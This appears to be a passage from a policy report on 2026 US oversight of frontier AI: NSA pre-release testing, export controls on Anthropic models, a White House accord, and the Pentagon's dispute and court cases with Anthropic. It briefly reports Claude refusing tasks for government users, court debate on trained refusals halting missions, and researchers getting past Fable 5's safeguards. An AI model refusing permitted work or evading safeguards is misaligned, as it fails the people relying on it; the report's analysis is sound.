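On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that built on these agreements and gave the NSA a central role. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a process in which officials develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then consults other security officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one that needs special handling.

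A developer may ask for this decision while it is still working on a model. It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners that the two choose together. These partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Some press reports say instead that the 30 days run up to the public release, which would put less pressure on a developer's schedule.

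The administration had planned a 90-day review window, which could have used up the entire lead of a model three months ahead of its competitors. It cancelled the first signing ceremony with hours to go, reportedly after objections from technology leaders including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licence. Trump signed twelve days later, with the window cut to 30 days and a clause stating that nothing in the same section authorises compulsory licensing.

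Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but refusing does not prevent it from being designated a covered model. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the NSA may assess models without telling their developers the result. Once a model is on sale, the agency can presumably test it much as any customer could. A developer that declines to take part therefore gives up its chance to explain or fix a problem first.

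Newsday reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. They had good reasons to welcome it, since officials had not yet written the detailed terms and a working voluntary system would help the companies argue against a compulsory one.

The public got less information after the order. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Testing continued internally, according to Tillipman, but customers and allied governments lost a source of independent findings.

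### The August deadlines and the unpublished framework

The order set a 2 July deadline for a clearinghouse where AI developers and operators of essential services would share information about software weaknesses. The White House announced the launch in mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The benchmark and the voluntary testing framework were due on 1 August.

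Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that a White House official said the framework was finished on schedule, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. More than ten companies attended. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that they were still discussing that day whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The law firm Spencer Fane considers the deadline missed because the government had not publicly confirmed a framework by then.

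At the briefing, officials told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was promoting American open-source AI at a security conference, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. The exclusion leaves a serious gap because testing before release matters most for open-weight models. If a danger emerges after release, a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

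The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The questions Conner lists as unresolved include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that American testers got access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, which cites Politico.

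A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. It need not be a permanent ban, and the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But if American officials finish their review shortly before the release date, an ally may have too little time to do useful tests of its own.

### Three routes from voluntary to required

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, argues that the government can make testing compulsory in practice without a licensing law by requiring it as a condition of selling AI to the state.

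Congress could require pre-release access through a purchasing statute, as it did for accessibility. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products met the standard, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents. Making one accessible product was cheaper than keeping separate government and commercial versions, so the purchasing rule also changed what private customers bought.

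The executive branch could also act through its own procurement rules. After a president issues an order, the White House budget office can turn it into guidance for agencies, and officials can then amend the federal purchasing regulations. Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" partly followed this process. The budget office issued principles for unbiased AI, and the Department of Energy wrote them into a contract clause that lets it terminate a supplier's contract for violating them.

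Tillipman's other precedents began as policy and became more binding over time. The budget office created FedRAMP, a common security review for cloud services, in 2011. Companies soon needed it in practice to sell cloud services to the government, and Congress put it into law in 2022. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which defence contractors may need to win work, grew out of a 2010 order on handling sensitive information. The Pentagon began adding it to contracts in late 2025, after years of industry resistance had narrowed and delayed it.

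An individual agency can act without a general rule by favouring tested models in a single tender, or by considering participation in testing when it judges whether a supplier is reliable. This pressure may be hard for companies to challenge and for courts to review because it is spread over thousands of separate contracts.

#### Minimum conditions and scoring advantages

An agency can reject any bidder that has not taken part in testing, or it can give participants extra points when it scores bids. Suppose participation earns 10 points and the contract goes to the bidder with the highest total. A developer that scores 82 on everything else but has not taken part loses to a participating rival that scores 75, because the rival's total is 85.

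Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful than a minimum condition at first, because it changes companies' behaviour before anyone announces a requirement. Once most serious bidders take part, the agency can make participation a minimum condition with little downside.

Agencies also have their own reasons to favour tested models. Few can judge a model's hacking ability themselves, and no official wants to have chosen the model behind a major cyberattack. Officials can cite the government's test to defend a purchase that goes wrong, even though "covered" is a warning about a model's capabilities, not an approval.

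#### Passing terms down the supply chain

A developer can face these conditions without signing a government contract. The Energy Department's clause applies to subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, a main contractor will want its model supplier to promise in writing to cooperate with audits, report incidents and meet any other conditions in the government contract. If the contractor falsely certifies compliance, it can face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

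Government purchases alone are too small to make a frontier developer accept a costly delay. Anthropic would lose more from a single day without sales than it could earn from the Pentagon order. Pressure through cloud companies and other contractors could affect much more revenue, but only if those companies also apply the government's conditions to their commercial business. They may instead offer government customers a separate list of approved models.

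Early testing is harder to confine to government sales than most contract terms, because developers usually sell the same model to everyone. Private customers also get the tested model, much as they got accessible software, but any delay affects all of the developer's sales. Tillipman's argument is therefore strongest for tests that fit developers' normal schedules. The government probably needs something stronger than procurement to hold back a finished model.

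### Secret tests and a secret standard

Tillipman accepts that the test questions should be secret, so that developers cannot train for them. Published attack methods could also help criminals. But she objects to keeping the standard secret as well. A developer does not know how capable a model must be for the NSA to designate it, has no right to see the assessment, and cannot use the order to challenge the result. It might contest an agency's published bidding rules in court, but probably could not contest the classified benchmark behind them.

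Some secrecy about the standard may also be justified. Publishing an exact threshold might let a developer train a model to score just below it, or reveal to a foreign government which attacks worry American officials most. But the government could still publish a general standard, for example that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended network without human help. It could keep the particular networks, tasks and scoring secret.

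Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish common methods and accredit outside testers, and that the NSA supply classified threat details in a confidential annex. This seems better than leaving the decision to the NSA alone, provided developers can also appeal to someone cleared to see the evidence. CAISI would need more legal authority and, as Winter and Bullock's comparison with Britain suggests, far more money.

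### An export order and a request

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government went well beyond voluntary testing. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The export rule did not forbid American customers from using them. A developer that could reliably verify nationality might have kept its domestic service running, which would have weakened the government's leverage considerably.

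The department acted after researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Their objection was reasonable, because restricting one model gives little protection if attackers can get the same help from another.

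Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. By then Anthropic had installed a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to give the government early access to future frontier models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, but did not define what change would justify this.

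The administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer the model only to organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). 高 reports that officials approved customers one by one. No published order compelled OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen the government force its closest rival's best models off the market.

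| Measure | Basis | Developer's freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements of 2024 and May 2026 | Consent | Free to decline |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | Executive order | No say over the designation, but free to withhold early access |
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, backed by criminal penalties | Had to comply or challenge the order in court |
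| Anthropic's promises when the restrictions ended | Consent, under threat of renewed controls | Free in form, but refusal could have prolonged the restrictions |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Consent to a government request | Free in form, but with reason to fear a similar order |

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose a general licensing system unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it. A licensing law might also face a free-speech challenge if courts treated a model's code or output as protected speech. Export law lets the government stop particular models, but it is a poor basis for routine decisions about every new release.

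Think tanks on both sides of American politics concluded that the system was no longer really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary approval regime in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) largely agrees. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, described the process as "almost vibes-based". This is fair criticism of the June decisions, which followed no published standard, but less so of the earlier testing agreements, under which developers had cooperated for nearly two years without any such order.

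According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, both OpenAI and Anthropic were unhappy with inconsistent reviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an industry regulator in which companies would have a large say, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a regulator could set clear rules quickly, but it would need enough independence to refuse a release its members wanted.

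### What the government can offer in return

The government can offer developers predictability by promising to finish its tests on a fixed date and not to impose new restrictions over dangers it has already examined. It can also help them find customers. Under the June order, CISA should help federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

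Security help may be one of the more valuable things a government can offer an AI developer. A hostile intelligence service can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery, and exploit unreported software flaws. A private company can encrypt its model weights, limit who may copy them, and watch for large data transfers, but it cannot intercept a foreign spy agency's messages or see much of what counterintelligence officers know about attacks on other companies.

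A security partnership could start with the government clearing a few of the developer's staff to receive secret warnings. Government hackers could then try to steal the model weights and show the developer how they got in. The government could also help check suppliers and vet people with access to the most sensitive systems. Vetting could cause frontier developers to lose some of their many foreign researchers.

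Suppose the theft of a leading model would cost its developer $5 billion in lost business, and government help would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. That help would be worth $250 million a year to the developer, more than eight times the $30 million it might spend to meet a condition of the Pentagon order. These probabilities are guesses, but the potential loss is so large that even a modest reduction in risk is valuable.

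However, the government would find it hard to threaten to withhold this help. If it believes a stolen model would strengthen China, it has to protect even an uncooperative developer. It could more credibly offer basic warnings to every frontier developer and reserve deeper help, such as government hackers or on-site specialists, for those that share their models early.

Early access can also increase the risk of theft if an agency stores its own copy of the weights, because thieves then have another target. Officials can avoid this by testing the model on the developer's servers, but the developer may then see their secret test questions. A secure facility at the developer's site, where government testers control the records, would reduce both risks at some extra cost.

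### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Microsoft had signed a testing agreement in May but did not sign the accord.

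According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems, and to set up an internal team to make sure this monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an external auditor and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangements.

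The companies' promises are voluntary and give the government much less than early access does. The auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, so officials may never see their findings. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public, so it might have a case against one that falsely claimed to have carried out an audit. This power is weaker than a right to inspect the model, but it makes breaking a public promise somewhat riskier.

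On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and its other leaders include the trade commission's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to report to the president, so the report is due in the first half of February 2027.

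Clayton suggested that the group may go further than the accord. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said it was considering compulsory incident reports after Anthropic's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. For now, the government relies on guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing, including shutting down unwanted behaviour and notifying the government.

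The six companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each should have an internal team and an external auditor in place, and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

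These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, though hiring an auditor on time reveals little about how much the auditor may examine. Unlike NASA's milestones for its cargo companies, the dates are not tied to payments. But both deadlines fall just before the Super Intelligence Force is due to report, so a company that misses them gives Clayton an argument for making the promises compulsory.

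The companies will also have a large say in what the auditors check. They plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Their involvement makes sense for the technical details, which they know better than most officials, but they have an incentive to choose standards they already meet.

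## The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Within eight months it was pressing Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. The Pentagon threatened the company's contract and much of its other business, but Anthropic refused.

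### Four agreements and one established supplier

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes Anthropic's deal as a two-year other transaction agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. The agreement's ceiling was the most the Pentagon could pay under it. If officials ordered only $15 million of work, Anthropic would receive $15 million. The four companies' ceilings totaled $800 million, but the Pentagon could compare their models for far less.

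Having four suppliers also gave the Pentagon more leverage over each, because if one refused a condition, the other three could take the order.

But Anthropic had a head start on the other three. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic had also obtained a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. On classified networks, Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software. Replacing it there would take months, even with the Pentagon's other agreements in place.

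### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording from December until early March.

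In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, giving officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this second instruction as covering refusals built into a model as well as written terms. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar rule.

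Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it.

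Amodei refused in public on 26 February.

### The bans and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the health department began removing Claude. The agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

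Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it had negotiated in a few days. The agreement allowed any lawful use and referred to existing rules on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped Claude reach the top of Apple's App Store. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment to OpenAI's agreement that, as quoted by Tillipman, rules out "intentionally" using the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The Pentagon had obtained its preferred terms from OpenAI within days, but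 public pressure then reversed some of OpenAI's concessions.

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations against Anthropic under two laws. Michael had given the reasons for them in a four-page memo the day before. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the notices the same day.

The administration again addressed ending AI contracts in a June 2026 national security memorandum. Tillipman explains that under an other transaction agreement like Anthropic's, the government has whatever termination rights the two sides negotiated.

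### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law.

The older law dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military networks through foreign-made technology. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* quotes its definition of supply chain risk, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how it works.

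#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the bans on 26 March and ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims on 27 August. She found that Anthropic was not an adversary under the 2010 law, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before he acted. No law allowed him to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

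The government's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed Claude Gov model. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test it first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

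Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The military had accepted the usage limits for two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also cited the "very close" email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model as inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She stressed that the Pentagon had always been free to buy from another supplier.

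#### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

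Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to count. The majority cited Claude's past refusals of tasks for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It reasoned that Anthropic might enforce its contractual limits through training, so that a defence system could "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

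The majority also found that the Pentagon had no suitable milder option. The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice the law requires, but the judges considered this harmless because notice would not have changed the decision. On free speech, they held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as also requiring malicious intent, because Congress meant it for threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

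The evidence behind the majority's fear of refusals is fairly thin. The refusals in the California record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But the military would eventually need a new version of Claude, which Anthropic would train. Testing would catch common refusals, though perhaps not one that appeared only in unusual combat conditions.

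The rulings are compatible because they interpret different laws, but the courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Anthropic's refusal to sign is a good explanation for ending the Pentagon's own purchases, but a weaker one for banning contractors' unrelated business with the company. Hegseth announced that ban on social media before he had made any formal finding.

#### The request for a rehearing

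On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing before either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argued the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections and that the judges had ignored evidence of retaliation.

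According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. That claim is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could apply to any supplier whose product has built-in restrictions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

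By 20 November the court had not announced a decision on the request, and the parties had not announced a settlement. That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### How exclusion reaches a developer's customers

The four measures against Anthropic differed greatly in scope.

| Measure | What Anthropic was shut out of | Position in November 2026 |
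|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use by any federal agency | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's announcement | All business with the military's contractors, suppliers and partners | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Contracts for national security systems | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld, with a rehearing request pending |

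Customers reacted before any court ruled. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with concerns about the bans. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another developer's model, although the FDA is not a defence agency. Trade associations reported cancelled contracts and said some companies did not know which rules applied to products they had already built with Claude.

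Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the loss were $3 billion, Anthropic would lose $900 million in profit at the 30% margin used in the earlier examples, fifteen times what it could earn from the whole $200 million agreement. Even a much smaller loss would have exceeded the profit from the Pentagon agreement.

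The surviving designation is considerably narrower. Mondaq explains that it covers only work under a Pentagon contract, and only once a contracting officer has applied it to that contract in writing. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore keep using Claude in its payroll office or for civilian customers. It would have to make a reasonable inquiry before declaring its Pentagon work free of Anthropic's products, and should be ready to document the separation. Some companies will probably find it easier to drop Claude altogether, which would extend the designation's effect beyond what the law requires.

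The Pentagon has also been slow to put the designation into force. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. But it had suggested that contractors must remove Claude from some systems even when they do not use it for a Pentagon contract, a requirement that may exceed the Pentagon's powers.

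#### Why the threat failed

Anthropic refused to drop the two limits even though billions of dollars may have been at risk. It told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. Judging by the reaction to OpenAI's deal, Anthropic might also have lost researchers and customers if it had accepted. In the bargaining rule, these factors make the cost of compliance, c, far higher than that of changing a contract.

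Anthropic could also doubt that accepting the terms would protect it. The government later told the California court that it feared the company might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the bans. A threat works only if the other side believes that complying will end it. On 24 February Hegseth had offered Anthropic a way to avoid the threatened action, so the company may have believed this then, but any developer now facing a similar demand has reason to doubt it.

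Exclusion has not seriously weakened Anthropic so far, though the company claims to have lost billions in business. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about four hundred times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The California injunction has protected it from the broadest bans since March, so its survival does not show that a developer could withstand all the bans for long.

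### The military's dependence on Claude

The Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic as a supplier while it was using Claude in combat. Tillipman cites Washington Post reports that Claude was helping to propose targets in the Iran war. According to the reports, commanders had come to depend on it so much that if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

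Hegseth's announcement shows the same dependence. He called Anthropic a national security risk but ordered it to keep serving the military for up to six months. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. The Pentagon would have needed neither the order nor the threat if it could have switched suppliers in a week.

Anthropic did not exploit this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic could not have switched off the models already deployed on military systems. A less cooperative supplier, or one that ran its model on its own servers, could have made a powerful threat of its own.

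The Pentagon's position improved with time. In November Michael said it was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities. Reaching that point had taken about nine months and a public dispute. The Pentagon would have avoided much of that delay if a second model had already been running on its classified networks.

The Pentagon still needs Anthropic, though. Michael described Mythos as a separate national security matter because it can find and repair software flaws, and news outlets reported in April that the NSA was using it. A developer with the best model for an important task keeps some leverage even over a government that has blacklisted it.

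### Limits in contracts, laws and software

Anthropic and OpenAI both said that they opposed domestic mass surveillance, but they protected their position in different ways.

| Type of limit | Example | Who decides whether a use is allowed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit contract term | Anthropic's two prohibitions | Both parties, then whoever settles their dispute | The developer may never learn of a violation |
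| Reference to existing law | OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon | The government, at least at first | It changes if the government reads the law differently |
| Technical safeguard | Programs that block requests, or refusals trained into a model | The developer | It may block a legitimate task |

An explicit prohibition is the clearest of these on paper. If a contract forbids fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon cannot use the model for one even if the law allows it. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's honesty or on someone reporting a violation. Even if a violation came to light, a court would usually award money months or years later. An agreement can include a faster procedure only if the Pentagon accepts it.

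OpenAI's wording gives the government more discretion. The surveillance clause begins "consistent with applicable laws", and the Pentagon interprets those laws first, often in secret. OpenAI says the contract applies the laws as they stand today, even if they later change. When Tillipman wrote in March, OpenAI had not published the full agreement, so outsiders could not check how this works.

Tillipman also worries about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign company's contacts, and it produces profiles of two hundred Americans who dealt with the company. The Pentagon could argue that it had not intended to monitor them. A better clause would define surveillance to include such profiles, or require the analyst to report and delete them.

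Technical safeguards can stop a forbidden use as it happens. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, controls access and monitoring, and can update the classifiers that check requests. However, in his memo, Hegseth tells officials to avoid models with restrictions on lawful military use. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, the published terms do not settle whose decision prevails. Altman has said only that he hopes the government will work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

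By this account, OpenAI has more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, which it could not change after delivery. Tillipman thinks the government preferred OpenAI's structure partly because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the model mid-operation, but the technical details suggest otherwise. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who would interpret the limits and whether it trusted the company than about who controlled the software.

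The Washington ruling makes technical safeguards legally riskier. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, the same reasoning could cover classifiers built by OpenAI or any other developer. A developer that wants to enforce a limit with a safeguard now has to consider that the Pentagon might cite that safeguard as grounds for excluding the developer.

### Reliable supply and limits on use

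The government's case starts from a commander's need to know in advance whether a system will work. Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Nobody could make such a call during a missile attack. He also said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but an officer planning the next operation might still wonder whether it would object to that one.

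Testing can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. At the court hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the military combined products from ten suppliers with ten sets of restrictions, it would be even harder to predict which one might stop a mission.

The government also argues that it has an authority that Amodei, whom nobody elected, lacks. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to both. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

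Anthropic replies that it never sought command over operations. It had accepted nearly every military use, had not objected to particular operations, and was willing to lose the contract. It opposed autonomous weapons because, having trained and tested Claude, it did not believe the model could control them reliably. A manufacturer that knows an engine fails at high temperatures should be able to refuse to sell it for that use. Such a limit protects soldiers and civilians and serves the government's interest in weapons that work.

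Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not foreseen how AI could be used for surveillance. Officials might lawfully obtain many scattered records about a person, which in the past nobody had time to connect. A model could connect them for millions of people at once, and a term permitting "any lawful use" would allow this until the law changed.

Anthropic's argument about weapons seems to me stronger than its argument about surveillance, because it rests on knowledge that the company has and the Pentagon partly lacks. It could also lead to a compromise in which the limit ends once a model passes an agreed test. The surveillance limit would remain even if Claude worked perfectly, so it is a judgement about how the state should treat its citizens. A company may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but one company's refusal is a poor way to set a rule for the whole country.

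The government is right that the military needs predictable tools and should not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Those are reasons to choose another supplier and allow time for the switch, but they do not justify punishing Anthropic's unrelated business, because doing so does not make weapons more reliable.

### Making policy by contract

Tillipman's objection applies to Anthropic's terms as much as to OpenAI's. Procurement law was made to help the government buy things, not to decide how far the state may watch its citizens or let machines kill. She wants Congress and the courts to decide those questions. A contract binds only its parties, may remain secret, and can change whenever they agree. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed over a weekend in response to public anger, and the public learned of the new wording from a social media post. The administration is also removing many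 standard procurement rules, which leaves more to private bargaining.

The best argument for setting limits by contract is that contracts can impose them now, while Congress may take years or never act. A developer can also write a limit for a particular model's weaknesses and revise it for the next one. Existing law still applies to the government whatever the contract allows, so an additional limit can only add protection. A statute would not solve the problem of secrecy either, since officials would still be the first to interpret it. Anthropic's refusal also made the "any lawful use" policy far more widely known.

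This reply justifies contract limits as a temporary measure, but such limits are weak because the Pentagon can switch to whichever developer asks for the fewest. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A law that applied to the military itself would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it chose.

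## Government shareholdings in AI companies

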